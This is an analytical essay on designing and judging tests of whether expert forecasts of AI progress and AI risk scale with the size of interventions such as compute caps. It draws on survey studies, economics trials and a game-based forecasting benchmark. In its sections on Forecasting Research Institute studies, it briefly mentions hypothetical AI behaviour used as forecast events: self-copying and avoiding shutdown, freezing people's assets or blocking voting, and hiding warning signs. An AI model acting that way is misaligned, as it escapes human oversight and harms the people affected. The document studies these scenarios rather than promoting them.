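With a strict cap, the risk is 25 per cent in dangerous futures and 5 per cent in the others. Half of the futures with a strict cap are dangerous, so the risk is 15 per cent if we learn only that a strict cap exists. If someone imposes a strict cap regardless of the danger, only 17 per cent of futures are dangerous, and the risk is 0.17 × 25 + 0.83 × 5 = 8.4 per cent.

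An expert who holds these beliefs and reads the question as asking what they would forecast if they learned of a cap will answer 15 per cent every time. The answers would look completely scope-insensitive, even though the expert believes that a strict cap halves the risk.

Learning that an effective policy was adopted can even raise the estimated risk. If governments adopted the strict cap only in dangerous futures, the risk given a strict cap would be 25 per cent, compared with about 15 per cent overall, even though the cap would have halved the risk in those futures. Someone who mistook this difference for the cap's effect would conclude that the cap increases risk.

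Most survey questions use wording like "if the government adopts a strict cap", which forecasters can read either as learning that the government has adopted the cap or as someone imposing it. Suppose everyone on a panel shares the beliefs in the table, but half use the first reading and half use the second. Their average answers would be 15.9 per cent for no cap, 13.8 for a mild cap and 11.7 for a strict one. Unless the question made clear that someone had imposed the cap, the panel would seem to respond half as strongly as its members really do.

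The bias can also make a policy look more effective than it is. A government that adopts one safety measure may be more careful in general, or may be dealing with companies that are willing to cooperate. Its policy is then evidence of lower risk beyond any reduction the policy itself causes, as with the API restrictions that usually came with export controls. An analyst would need to know what else a forecaster infers from a policy to tell whether a conditional forecast overstates or understates its effect.

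Experts in the Delphi study may also have inferred something about the world from the mitigations. Some may have thought that governments would act only if AI had already done visible damage, which would make the drop in risk look too small. Others may have pictured a generally better-run world, which would make it look too large. Estimates of every risk fell, so the first inference did not outweigh everything else, but this does not show how strong either inference was.

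### Events that would change forecasters' minds

Researchers sometimes want forecasts about learning. The Forecasting Research Institute used them in 2023 to find out why people disagree about AI risk, and published the results in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024). It brought together 11 people worried about AI and 11 sceptics (nine of them superforecasters) for eight weeks of reading and debate. The worried group's median forecast of the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 fell from 25 to 20 per cent, while the sceptics' median rose from 0.10 to 0.12 per cent.

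The participants looked for questions that would be resolved by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds. One of the strongest was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI could copy itself and avoid shutdown. The sceptics said a real demonstration would move them more than theoretical arguments had, and the worried group would be reassured if AI progressed for years without one. Yet the answer to one of the best near-term questions was expected to close the gap between the groups by only about 5 per cent, or 1.2 of the 22.7 percentage points separating a typical pair.

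That 5 per cent is an average over the possible answers, weighted by how likely each one is. An event that would completely change someone's mind adds little to the average if they think it almost certainly won't happen. The 5 per cent figure therefore can't show how strongly participants would respond to the event itself, or whether a more dramatic version would move them further.

The two groups' forecasts were much closer when the question was whether AI would have severe negative effects on humanity within the next thousand years. The sceptics gave this a 30 per cent chance and the worried group 40 per cent. The question covered a longer period but also counted more outcomes, such as very low human well-being, so the sceptics' rise from 0.12 to 30 per cent does not isolate the effect of the longer period.

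*Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) reports a related study by the institute. Interviews with 21 experts and three superforecasters produced 75 questions about events that might signal a change in the risk of human extinction from AI by 2100. Eight superforecasters and 11 experts then evaluated a smaller set in detail, estimating the probability of each event and the risk of extinction if it happened. The link between an event and extinction did not have to be causal, and the interviewers did not ask whether it was.

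This matters for the only policy among the questions, government restrictions on compute. By the institute's measure, learning whether governments had restricted compute would resolve only 0.13 per cent of the superforecasters' uncertainty about extinction. They may have thought the restrictions were unlikely or useless. Or they may have thought restrictions would reduce the risk but also be a sign of danger, so the two effects cancelled out, as in the example with the caps.

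### A warning that raises the risk

Of the questions about events by 2030, both groups found the same one most informative. It was whether AI systems would shut many people in some country out of ordinary life, for instance by freezing the assets of at least 1 per cent of the population for more than a year, or by keeping at least 5 per cent of adults from voting in a national election. The study's term for this is a "warning shot". On average, the experts thought extinction 1.9 times as likely if it happened, which would raise their average estimate from 17 to about 32 per cent. The superforecasters, whose average estimate was 0.25 per cent, thought extinction 13.4 times as likely.

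The experts' risk was already so high that a 13-fold increase would have taken it above 100 per cent, so the gap between 1.9 and 13.4 doesn't show that superforecasters are more sensitive to warnings. Under the averaging rule, anyone whose risk would rise 13.4-fold can give the event a chance of at most about 7.5 per cent. One very strong opinion also pushed up the question's score.

Aldred, who had written up the Metaculus workshop, found the experts' answer surprising. In a comment on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the study, Aldred agreed that such an event would suggest that AI is more dangerous than people had thought, but said it could also spur companies, governments and the public to act, and so lower the risk overall. Workshop participants had expected such a reaction. Aldred also noted that the most dangerous AI systems might be good at giving no warning, which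 would make a visible warning less alarming.

The researchers replied that only four to six experts had answered the question, so the result could be a fluke. They suggested that experts might expect a weak reaction to this event, or think it especially hard to recover from, since it involves people losing control of their own affairs rather than deaths or damage. They also noted that many of the same experts had considered "escalating warning shots" that kill large numbers of people or do great damage in the adversarial collaboration. The worried group said that its estimate of existential risk would fall after such events, mostly because society would respond.

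The two results are compatible if small warnings mainly reveal danger and large ones force governments to act. The risk would then rise with the size of the event at first and later fall, and a tester who expected it to move in only one direction would wrongly judge a considered answer to be confused. But the events also differed in kind, and the groups were tiny. Each question also covered everything above a minimum size, as did METR's question about a threefold acceleration.

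## Forecasts of interventions checked against results

Nobody has measured how AI progress responds to compute caps of different severity, so we can't check forecasts that stay flat across those caps against results. For other interventions, economists have run trials that gave people different amounts of the same thing, and have asked experts to predict the result at each amount.

### Pressing buttons for one cent or ten

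DellaVigna and Pope (2017), in *What Motivates Effort?*, paid 9,861 online workers a dollar each to press the "a" and "b" keys alternately for ten minutes, with a point for each pair. They assigned the workers at random to 18 groups of about 550. The groups' instructions differed in one paragraph, which promised a bonus or gave some other reason to try hard.

The forecasters were 208 academics, mostly behavioural economists, experimental economists and psychologists. They saw the average scores of three groups: 1,521 points with no bonus, 2,029 with a bonus of 1 cent per 100 points, and 2,175 with 10 cents per 100 points. They then predicted the averages of the other 15 groups. Five forecasters, drawn by lot, would win up to $1,000 depending on their accuracy. DellaVigna and Pope did not look at those 15 results until they had all the forecasts, so they could not choose comparisons to make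 the experts look bad.

Several groups differed only in the size or delay of the payment:

| Change in the incentive | Change experts expected (points) | Actual change (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Payment to charity, from 1 to 10 cents | +103 | +11 |
| Bonus for reaching 2,000 points, from 40 to 80 cents | +52 | +52 |
| Payment to the worker, from 1 to 4 cents | +28 | +103 |
| Payment to the worker, from 4 to 10 cents | +118 | +43 |
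| Delay before payment, from a day to two weeks | −96 | −25 |
| Delay before payment, from two to four weeks | −38 | −34 |

In the charity groups, the Red Cross received 1 cent or 10 cents for every 100 points. The experts expected far too large a difference between the two groups, which is the opposite of scope insensitivity. They predicted 103 points, more than the actual difference even after allowing for chance variation of about 73 points either way.

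The workers, rather than the experts, were insensitive to how much the charity received. DellaVigna and Pope conclude that they worked for the warm glow of helping, much as Kahneman and Knetsch had said of people who offer money for public services. The experts could have predicted this, because five earlier studies had found, on average, almost no extra effort when a charity received more. Toma and Bell's participants made a similar mistake when they overestimated how much other people's valuations would rise with a programme's impact.

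Forecasters can predict how an outcome changes with the size of an intervention even when they misjudge its level. For the two bonuses for reaching 2,000 points, the experts' forecasts were both 181 points too low, so they predicted the difference in scores between the bonuses exactly. The exact match is partly luck, since the margin of error on that difference was 66 points.

The 4-cent payment is the clearest case in which the experts predicted too small a response. They already knew the scores for 1 cent and 10 cents, and a straight line between them gives 2,078 points for 4 cents. The first cent had added 508 points and the next nine only 146, so returns were diminishing and the forecast should have been above the line. DellaVigna and Pope fitted a simple model of effort to the three known scores and got 2,116, close to the actual 2,132. The experts' average forecast was 2,057, below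 even the straight line.

All of these were internal tests. The experts saw every group on one page, with related groups next to each other, which may have encouraged them to expect a difference between 1 cent and 10 cents for charity. Experts who each saw only one of the two payments might have given forecasts that were closer together.

### Lost wallets, cash grants and high stakes

Economists did not predict that people would report lost wallets more often when the wallets held more money. For *Civic honesty around the globe*, Cohn, Maréchal and colleagues handed in more than 17,000 wallets at banks, hotels, police stations and similar places in 40 countries, and recorded whether anyone emailed the supposed owner. Across the United States, the United Kingdom and Poland, people reported 46 per cent of the wallets with no money, 61 per cent of those with $13.45 and 72 per cent of those with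 $94.15. A group of 279 academic economists, asked about the United States, predicted 69, 69 and 66 per cent. The changes they predicted also differed significantly from those in the American results alone.

Most of the economists thought the amount of money mattered, but their opposing predictions cancelled out, which makes them look scope-insensitive on average. Of the economists, 49 per cent predicted that people would return fewer wallets as the money increased and 29 per cent predicted that they would return more, so at most 22 per cent could have given the same answer for every amount. A panel of AI experts could produce the same flat average if some thought a stricter treaty would lower the risk of disaster and others thought it would raise it.

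Cash grants are closer to the policies that governments ask about. In *How Effective Is (More) Money?* (2024), Jaroszewicz, Hauser and colleagues gave each of 5,243 low-income Americans $2,000, $500 or nothing, then surveyed them after one, six and 15 weeks. Before nearly all of the results were available, 477 social scientists and policymakers predicted the effects on finances, mental well-being, thinking and health. They expected both grants to help on every measure and the larger one to help more. They predicted that $2,000 would raise the index of finances by 0.49 standard deviations after one week.

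Neither the $500 nor the $2,000 grant improved any of the four measures, and their results did not differ. People who received money reported somewhat worse finances, mental well-being and health than those who received none. More people dropped out of the group without a grant, but Jaroszewicz and colleagues calculate that this is very unlikely to have hidden a meaningful benefit. They favor the explanation that the money made recipients think harder about bills it couldn't cover.

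Bank records, which 43 per cent of participants shared, show that spending depended strongly on the size of the grant. In the first two weeks, people given $500 spent an extra $26 a day and people given $2,000 spent an extra $82. Quadrupling the grant therefore about tripled the effect on spending but did not improve well-being. Tightening a cap on compute could likewise sharply reduce the size of training runs without changing the number of new algorithms, so a test has to measure the same outcome that the experts forecast.

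In *Cognitive Biases*, Enke, Gneezy and colleagues gave 1,236 students in a Nairobi laboratory reasoning problems with no bonus, a bonus of up to $1.30, or a bonus of up to $130, which was more than most of them had to live on for a month. A panel of 68 researchers predicted that each increase in the bonus would improve performance by 25 per cent. The largest bonus made students spend about 40 per cent longer on the problems, but in five of the six tasks they made about as many errors as with the $1.30 bonus.

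The charity payments, cash grants and reasoning problems can't reveal scope insensitivity, because the true effects barely changed with size and a forecaster who ignored size would have done well on all three. These cases do show that experts often expect size to matter, at least when they see the amounts together. A trial can detect experts responding too little only if the true effect changes with size, as it did for the wallets, the 2,000-point bonuses and the payments to workers. The average forecast moved too little or the wrong way for the wallets, by the right amount for the bonuses, and by too little and then too much for the payments.

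Some of the excess may come from a general tendency to expect interventions to work. *Forecasting Social Science* (DellaVigna and Vivalt, 2025) examined 53,298 forecasts for 100 research projects, 66 of which had results. Forecasters overestimated effects on average, but the average forecast predicted well which effects would be larger. A forecaster who doubles the predicted effect for every size of an intervention also doubles the differences between those predictions, and so could pass a scope test because of an unrelated error. More confident forecasters were also less accurate, which is another reason not to use stated confidence to identify those who have thought hardest about size.

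### Language models forecasting a copied world

A trial can show the effect of a wage or a grant because it has many participants. A war or a change of government happens in only one world, so nobody sees what would have happened without it. *ForecastBench-Sim* (June 2026) avoids this problem by using Freeciv, a strategy game in which several civilisations build cities, trade and fight. Language models read a report on a game at turn 60 and forecast its later turns. The researchers can copy the saved game, change one thing, and play the copy forward to see what the change does.

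The researchers either switched a civilisation's government to a republic or added 500 gold to its treasury. They scored each model's baseline and conditional forecasts against the altered game using the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if not), so lower is better. The *intervention gain* is how much lower the conditional forecast's score is than the baseline's. All nine models had a positive average gain, between 0.029 and 0.057 for the republic and between 0.013 and 0.062 for the gold.

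A positive gain shows that a model moved closer to the truth, but not whether it moved too little or too much. If the baseline is 40 per cent and the intervention raises the true probability to 60 per cent, a forecast of 60 per cent gives an expected gain of 0.2² = 0.04. Forecasts of 45 and 75 per cent both give 0.2² − 0.15² = 0.0175, although the first responds too little to the intervention and the second too much.

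In the control that replaced the republic with an empty condition, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had a Brier score of 0.165, close to its baseline of 0.169. With the real change of government, its score rose to 0.360, worse than the 0.25 it would have scored by always forecasting 50 per cent. The model evidently reacted to the content of the condition, but this did not make its forecasts accurate.

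This result seems to conflict with the gains, and *ForecastBench-Sim* does not explain the difference. Opus 4.5 was not one of the nine models, so it may have misjudged what a republic does. The altered games may also have been harder to predict than the originals. If so, a model could score worse on the altered games than on the originals and still do better than its baseline forecast would have done on the altered games.

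Neither intervention varied in size. A republic has no natural scale, but the amount of gold could be varied. In the one game whose report the paper prints, no civilisation had more than 455 gold at turn 60, so an extra 500 would more than double any treasury. Versions with an extra 50 and an extra 5,000 gold would show whether models forecast different effects for a small windfall and an enormous one. The researchers suggest replaying the same game many times with different random numbers, which would give a probability instead of a single outcome. Doing that for each amount would show how that probability actually changes with the amount of gold, without assuming a model of the relationship.

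The benchmark varies the time frame of forecasts from 30 to 210 turns ahead. On questions about quantities such as gold or cities, the models' average error was almost five times as large at the longest time frame as at the shortest. Some increase is unavoidable, but the models also failed to allow for it. For each treasury, they gave a figure that it should have only a 10 per cent chance of falling below, but at the two longest time frames, treasuries fell below that figure about half the time. Either the models widened their uncertainty ranges too little for longer forecasts, or they were too optimistic throughout the later game. The paper does not test whether a model's forecasts under several conditions obey the rules of probability, and leaves this for future work.

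All of these models date from 2025, and newer ones may do better. The benchmark also provides little evidence yet about human forecasters. In a pilot, ten members of the public forecast 24 quantities without any intervention, and their combined forecast was no better than assigning equal probability to every possible answer.

### Real interventions as checks on AI forecasts

AI experts have a harder task than any of these forecasters. The academics in DellaVigna and Pope's study knew the results for three sizes of payment and were predicting ten minutes of work. Someone forecasting AI under a compute cap has no measured results for smaller caps and has to predict years ahead. The laboratory trial of novices with AI, which forecasters misjudged badly, tested only one level of access. Still, the economists' record shows that experts don't always respond too little. Stretching the forecasts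 for charity payments or cash grants further apart to correct for insensitivity would have made them worse.

Real interventions could test AI forecasts if experts recorded their answers beforehand, but a single intervention provides little evidence of whether experts account correctly for an intervention's size. Suppose one expert forecasts that a milestone will arrive in 2031 under either a mild or a severe cap, while another forecasts 2031 under the mild cap and 2040 under the severe one. If a government imposes the mild cap and the milestone arrives in 2031, both experts' forecasts for that cap are correct. The result doesn't show which expert's forecast for the severe cap was better, because that cap was never imposed.

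Training pauses have this problem, and so far they have also been short. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October 2026, according to its own *Managing frontier AI risk*. If time horizon doubles every four months, losing 11 days leaves it about 6 per cent shorter than it would have been, too little to notice among the ordinary differences between models. The pause also followed a security failure and came with new controls on training, which could themselves cause delays. It would be better to forecast the date of a company's next release than its models' abilities, and experts could give dates for pauses of two weeks, three months and a year. Checking whether those dates shift by the right amount as the pause gets longer would require several actual pauses of different lengths.

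Export controls offer more variety, because governments can tighten them in stages and they restrict some countries and companies more than others. For each proposed limit on chip sales, experts could forecast how much compute each company will have and how far its models will trail the leaders. Comparing these forecasts with results would require accounting for smuggling and stockpiled chips. Governments may also tighten controls because a rival is catching up, in which case strict controls would coincide with fast progress even if they slowed it.

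A company could run the cleanest check by randomly assigning compute limits of different sizes to its research teams. It might give some teams their usual compute, others half and others a quarter, and measure their progress on similar projects after three months. Outside experts would forecast all three results before the trial began. The teams with less compute could still borrow ideas from the others, so the measured loss would probably understate the effect of an industry-wide cap.

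## Designing and analysing a test of response to size

Testing whether experts take the size of a cut in compute into account requires only forecasts and a well-written set of questions. This is much easier than an experiment with real cuts, because few AI companies would let outsiders ration their research teams' compute at random. The test could ask about growth in the world's AI compute falling by 0, 25, 50, 75 or 90 per cent. At each level, experts would forecast the year in which AI has an even chance of being able to complete the year-long software project, and the probability that AI causes a disaster during 2035 that kills at least a million people.

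### Writing the question

The scenario might read:

> Imagine that from 1 January 2027, the world's computing power for AI grows more slowly than you expect. A lottery has set the cut in growth at 50 per cent. For example, if you expected computing power to grow 2.6-fold a year, it grows 1.6-fold instead. The cut applies in every country, nobody can evade it, and it never ends. Companies and governments can react to it as they like.

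The versions differ only in the size of the cut and the reduced growth rate. The severe version must not include a story about a treaty or a crisis that the mild version lacks.

The lottery makes the cut an intervention, because a number drawn at random reveals nothing about the state of AI.

The question includes an example of yearly growth because "growth falls by half" has two meanings. Compute that grows 2.6-fold a year increases by 160 per cent a year. Halving that percentage gives 80 per cent, or 1.8-fold a year, and 110 times as much compute after eight years. Halving the number of doublings per year gives 1.6-fold a year and only 46 times as much compute after eight years. The models of AI progress use doublings, so the question should too.

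| Cut in growth | Growth per year | Compute at the start of 2035 (start of 2027 = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.60-fold | 2,100 |
| 25% | 2.05-fold | 310 |
| 50% | 1.61-fold | 46 |
| 75% | 1.27-fold | 6.8 |
| 90% | 1.10-fold | 2.1 |

"Hold everything else fixed" is good advice for wording a question, but it is ambiguous when applied to the world the question describes. Companies that can't buy more chips might hire more researchers, which would partly offset the effect of having less compute. A question that rules out this response measures the effect of compute alone, while one that allows it measures the effect of the policy. Either is a legitimate thing to forecast, but leaving the choice to the reader is a mistake, since some experts would then include the extra researchers and others wouldn't.

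The risk question also needs a fixed year. If it were about the year in which AI completes the project, a severe cut would move that year into the 2040s or later and give society more time to prepare. The answers would then mix the effect of less capable AI with the effect of more time.

At the zero level, the lottery sets the cut at 0 per cent, so growth is whatever the expert already expected. Experts should also give a plain baseline forecast in an earlier session, with no mention of a lottery. If someone's baseline is 2031 and their answer for a cut of 0 per cent is 2033, the scenario itself has moved the forecast by two years. An analyst who compared a 50 per cent cut only with the plain baseline would wrongly count those two years as part of the effect of the cut.

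### Recording the benchmark first

A tester who chooses a benchmark after seeing the answers can make almost any panel look sensitive or insensitive. Testers should therefore record the benchmark, the expected direction and the rules for excluding answers in a public registry before seeing any answers. Enke and colleagues did this for their 30 experiments, each of which varied a number and predicted the direction of its effect.

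For dates, the benchmark can be the compute-slowdown model of Whitfill and colleagues, in which the wait is inversely proportional to the rate of compute growth left after the cut. Risk has no comparable published model, but each expert's own baseline forecast can serve as the benchmark. An expert who thinks AI progresses in proportion to compute growth should expect as much progress from eight years at half speed as from four years at full speed. AI at the start of 2035 would then be about as capable as this expert had expected for the start of 2031, so, to a first approximation, the expert's risk forecast for 2035 under a 50 per cent cut should match their baseline forecast for 2031.

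Take an imaginary expert who expects AI to manage the project at the start of 2031, and whose yearly risk doubles every two years to reach 1 per cent in 2035:

| Cut in growth | Project completed | AI in 2035 is as capable as expected for | Risk in 2035 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2031 | 2035 | 1% |
| 25% | 2032 | 2033 | 0.5% |
| 50% | 2035 | 2031 | 0.25% |
| 75% | 2043 | 2029 | 0.13% |
| 90% | 2067 | late 2027 | 0.08% |

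The risk column leaves out some effects. Eight years of slower progress would give governments more time to build defences, but also give more people time to get hold of dangerous models. Experts who think either effect is large can say so, and the tester can adjust their benchmark before they see any cuts.

To calculate a benchmark for each expert, the tester needs to ask in the first session for the baseline date, the baseline risk for several years up to 2035, and a view on how much compute matters. The compute question could be what share of the normal pace of progress would remain if compute growth halved permanently. Suppose another expert with the same baseline says 80 per cent. Extending that answer with a power law implies that a 90 per cent cut would leave 48 per cent of the pace. The project would slip only to 2035, and the risk would fall to 0.23 per cent. An expert with these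 beliefs who forecasts 2067 under the severe cut has overreacted, even though 2067 matches the published model exactly.

These questions may teach experts to think about size. Leaving two weeks between them and the main session would help, as in the Wisconsin survey about lakes and wolves. A random quarter of the panel could also answer the compute question only at the end. If that quarter responds less to the size of the cut than everyone else, asking it earlier has influenced the result.

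### Room for small probabilities

In the example, a full response lowers the risk from 1 per cent to 0.08 per cent. A form that accepts only whole percentages would record 1 per cent at the zero level and either 0 or 1 per cent at every other level, whatever the expert believed. The form must therefore allow smaller numbers, but how it allows them can greatly change the answers.

In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which specialists and superforecasters debated threats to humanity for four months (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, 2025). The institute also surveyed several hundred members of the public. In the 80,000 Hours interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, Karger, the institute's research director, reports that the public's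 median probability of human extinction by 2100 was 5 per cent from any cause and 2 per cent from AI. The institute then gave the same people eight or ten examples of unlikely events with their true probabilities and asked again. The medians fell to 1 in 15 million for any cause and 1 in 30 million for AI, a 600,000-fold drop for AI even though respondents had received no new information about it.

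The second version used both odds and examples, so either could have caused the drop. Readers argued about this in the comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*. One thought odds alone would cause it, because people see "1 in a million" used for lotteries and percentages used for elections. Another suspected the examples and proposed a test with two groups. One group would see rare events as percentages, such as a 0.0003 per cent lifetime chance of dying from lightning, and the other would see common events as odds, such as a 1 in 2 chance of tails.

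An employee of the institute, writing in a personal capacity, expected the effect to be smaller among experts, because most of them already had views on these risks, and among superforecasters, because they are used to probabilities. That is plausible, but as another commenter replied, an effect much smaller than 600,000-fold could still be very large. At the time of the interview, the institute had not tried the comparison on either group.

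Persoskie and Downs (2015), in *Experimental tests of risk ladders in the elicitation of perceived likelihood*, found that people gave very different estimates of the same unlikely hazards depending on whether they answered as "1 in x" or "x in 100,000". Showing them known risks for comparison reduced gross overestimates of rare events but did not shrink the difference between formats.

A response format that multiplies every answer by the same factor does little harm to a scope test. If asking for odds turns 1 per cent into 0.01 per cent and 0.25 per cent into 0.0025 per cent, the expert still expects a 50 per cent cut to remove three quarters of the risk. Formats that distort some levels more than others are more harmful, and a list of example events can have this effect. When Karger's team removed the rarest events from the list, several people chose the lowest number that remained, perhaps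 meaning only "very unlikely". In a scope test with five levels, someone who does this every time gives five identical forecasts because of the list.

The main form should therefore leave out examples, though they may still be useful as a check once the forecasts are in. During the interview, Karger asked the host, Luisa Rodriguez, for the chance that a person in the United States dies from a bee or wasp sting. Rodriguez first guessed less than 1 in a million, then 1 in 70,000 after hearing that the figure for lightning was about 1 in 300,000. The answer was about 1 in 50,000. Karger stressed that nobody yet knew whether such comparisons help on average. A few questions of this kind would show whether an expert can tell a chance of 1 in 1,000 from one of 1 in 100,000. If not, that expert's flat forecasts for AI provide little evidence about compute. Morris, writing with the institute in 2023,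 proposed a related check of whether forecasters' judgments about very small probabilities contradict one another.

*The Improbability Scale* addresses the problem of small numbers by replacing a probability *p* with −log₁₀(*p*), so that a chance of 1 in 100 becomes 2 and a chance of 1 in 10,000 becomes 4. Being struck by lightning in a given year scores 5.4. Halving a risk adds 0.3, whatever its starting level, which suits an analysis based on ratios. But higher numbers mean lower risks, which is easy to get backwards, and an expert who rounds to whole numbers can express only tenfold changes.

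Counting cases out of a fixed large number is simpler. *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023) recommends considering such frequencies for probabilities below 1 per cent, and warns against comparing "1 in x" figures because readers may think 1 in 700 is more likely than 1 in 500. Experts could enter a number of cases out of a million and see it repeated as a percentage, for instance "2,500 in a million, or 0.25 per cent". Everyone should use this form at every level.

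Questions about dates also need a format that leaves room for answers to differ. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025), a survey of AI researchers and the public, asked some respondents for probabilities by fixed years and others for the years matching fixed probabilities. In the compute test, no single year works well for all five cuts. The chance of AI managing the project by 2035 might be close to one with no cut and close to zero with a 90 per cent cut, which leaves little room for differences at either end. Asking for the year by which AI has an even chance of managing the project avoids this, provided that experts can also answer "after 2100" or "never".

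### One level or several

An external test shows each expert only one cut, so experts get no hint that its size matters, but differences of opinion between them can easily hide the effect of the cut. An internal test removes those differences by showing each expert more than one cut. It is easier to pass, though, because anyone who sees 25 per cent and then 75 per cent will realise that the second answer should be a later date, even if they have no idea how much later.

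In 2003, Dan Ariely, George Loewenstein and Drazen Prelec called this combination of sensible differences and arbitrary levels "coherent arbitrariness". In one of their experiments, students heard an unpleasant noise. Some then considered whether they would listen again for 10 cents, and others for 50 cents. They all then named their price for listening to noises of several lengths. Students wanted more for longer noises, but those who had considered 50 cents wanted more than those who had considered 10.

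Forecasts could follow the same pattern. Imagine two groups of experts who meet the same two cuts in opposite orders:

| | Date for a 25% cut | Date for a 75% cut |
|---|---|---|
| Group that sees 25% first | 2033 | 2038 |
| Group that sees 75% first | 2030 | 2033 |

Both groups gave 2033 as their first answer, whichever cut they saw first, so the first answers show no response to size. Each group then moved to a later date if the second cut was larger and an earlier date if it was smaller. As a result, the larger cut has the later date within each group, by five years in one and three in the other, and an analyst who averaged over the groups would report a four-year response.

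A single survey can collect both kinds of evidence by showing each expert a randomly chosen level first. The expert answers both questions for that level and briefly explains the answers, without knowing that more levels will follow. The other four levels then appear one at a time in random order, and experts cannot return to earlier screens. Enke and colleagues' registered plan also randomised the order separately for each participant. The first answers form an external test, and the complete set forms an internal one. Comparing the later answers of experts who started at different levels shows how much the starting level affected those answers.

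At the end, a screen can show all five answers together and let experts revise them. The analyst should keep both the original and revised forecasts. Toma and Bell found that a side-by-side display made officials respond more to impact, so the revised forecasts will probably look more sensitive to size than the originals. They may also be better forecasts, which matters if a government intends to use them.

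### How many experts

The number of experts depends on how much they disagree. In the survey about AI and biological risk, the middle half of baseline forecasts ran from 0.005 to 1 per cent. In base-10 logarithms, that is a distance of 2.3. The middle half of a bell curve spans 1.35 standard deviations, so the standard deviation is

2.3 / 1.35 ≈ 1.7

A forecast one standard deviation from the centre of this curve is off by a factor of about 50. Against that background, a cut that halves the risk moves the logarithm by only 0.3. For an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference between two groups at the usual 5 per cent significance level, the standard formula gives

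experts per level = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (1.7 / 0.3)² ≈ 500

Five levels would require 2,500 experts. The 2023 survey of AI researchers had 2,778 respondents, so this is just about possible, but nearly all of them would have to answer this question. Paying them $50 each, as that survey did, would cost about $125,000. Choosing better forecasters would not help much. Parry and colleagues report that among the 15 people who had best predicted the laboratory trial, the middle half of forecasts ranged from 0.01 to 0.725 per cent. That spread would still require about 330 experts per level.

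If the same people answer at both levels, most of their disagreement drops out, because someone with a low forecast at one level will usually have a low forecast at the other. What remains depends on ρ, the correlation between a person's two answers:

experts in total = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 2(1 − ρ) × (1.7 / 0.3)²

With ρ = 0.95, the total is about 25, or 27 with a correction for small samples. Even with a correlation this high, experts can disagree widely about the effect of the cut. If the cut halves the risk on average, an expert one standard deviation to one side of that average would expect the risk to fall sevenfold, and one the same distance to the other side would expect it to rise by about 70 per cent.

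The plain baseline from the first session allows a more efficient external test. Each expert still sees only one cut, but the analyst adjusts the answer for what the same expert forecast without a cut. This removes much of the disagreement between experts without revealing that others saw cuts of different sizes.

| Test of a halving in risk | ρ = 0.8 | ρ = 0.9 | ρ = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different people, no baseline (per level) | 500 | 500 | 500 |
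| Different people, adjusted for baseline (per level) | 180 | 95 | 50 |
| Same people at both levels (total) | 100 | 50 | 25 |

For the middle row, ρ is the correlation between the baseline and the later forecast. It is probably lower than the correlation between two answers in one sitting, because people partly forget their answers from two weeks before. A pilot with 30 or 40 experts would give a rough estimate of both correlations. The analyst should also check why a correlation is high, because experts who give the same number every time raise it without responding to size.

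Testing forecasts of dates takes fewer experts than testing forecasts of risk. If the middle half of experts expect to wait between three and 12 years for the project, the standard deviation of the base-10 logarithm of the wait is about 0.45. In the proportional model, a 50 per cent cut doubles the wait, and about 35 experts per level would be enough to detect that without any baseline. A panel of 250, with 50 starting at each level, would therefore be more than large enough for dates. For risk, it would be just large enough if the correlation with the baseline is 0.95, and too small if it is 0.8.

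These figures are for detecting that experts respond at all. Showing that they respond less than the benchmark is harder. If the average response is half as large as expected on the logarithmic scale, distinguishing it from a full response means detecting a difference of 0.15 instead of 0.3, which takes four times as many people. The internal test at ρ = 0.95 would then need about 100 people, which a panel of 250 could still provide.

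The formulas also assume that forecasts follow a bell curve, and the biological-risk forecasts did not. Their median was 0.3 per cent, and on a logarithmic scale the lower quartile was more than three times as far from the median as the upper quartile was. A tester with pilot data could instead simulate panels by sampling from the real answers, then count how often the planned analysis finds the effect.

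Some experts will also drop out. In the persuasion tournament, 51 per cent of experts did so, compared with 19 per cent of superforecasters, according to a comment on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement. One participant recalled spending about 90 minutes on a single forecast. Two short sessions should lose fewer people than a four-month tournament, but the analyst must still report how many experts dropped out after seeing each level first. If experts who find a 90 per cent cut absurd drop out, those who remain will be the ones who take it seriously, and the groups will no longer be comparable despite random assignment.

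### From answers to slopes

The analysis starts with one person's five dates. Suppose an expert whose baseline is the start of 2031 answers 2031, 2032, 2033, 2035 and 2039. Counted from the start of 2027, the waits are 4, 5, 6, 8 and 12 years. A straight line fitted to the logarithm of the wait against the logarithm of the share of growth that remains has a slope of −0.46. The proportional model implies −1, so this expert has moved in the right direction but less than half as far as that model implies. The 80 per cent answer about compute in the earlier example implies a slope of −0.32, and by that standard the same dates would be an overreaction.

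A slope alone doesn't show the shape of the response. Another expert might answer 2031 for all cuts up to 50 per cent, then 2043 and 2067. The slope is −1.1, close to the benchmark, even though this person gave the same date for losing none and losing half of compute growth. That may be a reasoned threshold, if the expert thinks companies have far more compute than their researchers can use. Plotting each person's five answers is easy and would show this pattern.

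For risk, the analyst can regress the logarithm of each expert's forecast on the logarithm of the risk implied by their own model. A slope of one means the expert applied the model in full, and a slope of zero means the forecast did not change. Experts may also describe their own models inaccurately, and these errors pull the average slope below one even if the forecasts are perfect. Asking the question about compute in two ways would show how large the errors are.

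The slopes should be reported with the share of experts who gave identical answers at all five levels and the share who moved against the registered direction at least once. An average slope of half the benchmark could mean that every expert responded half as much as the benchmark, or that half of the experts responded in full and the rest not at all. A government might improve the first panel's forecasts by stretching everyone's answers, but doing so with the second panel would make the good forecasts worse.

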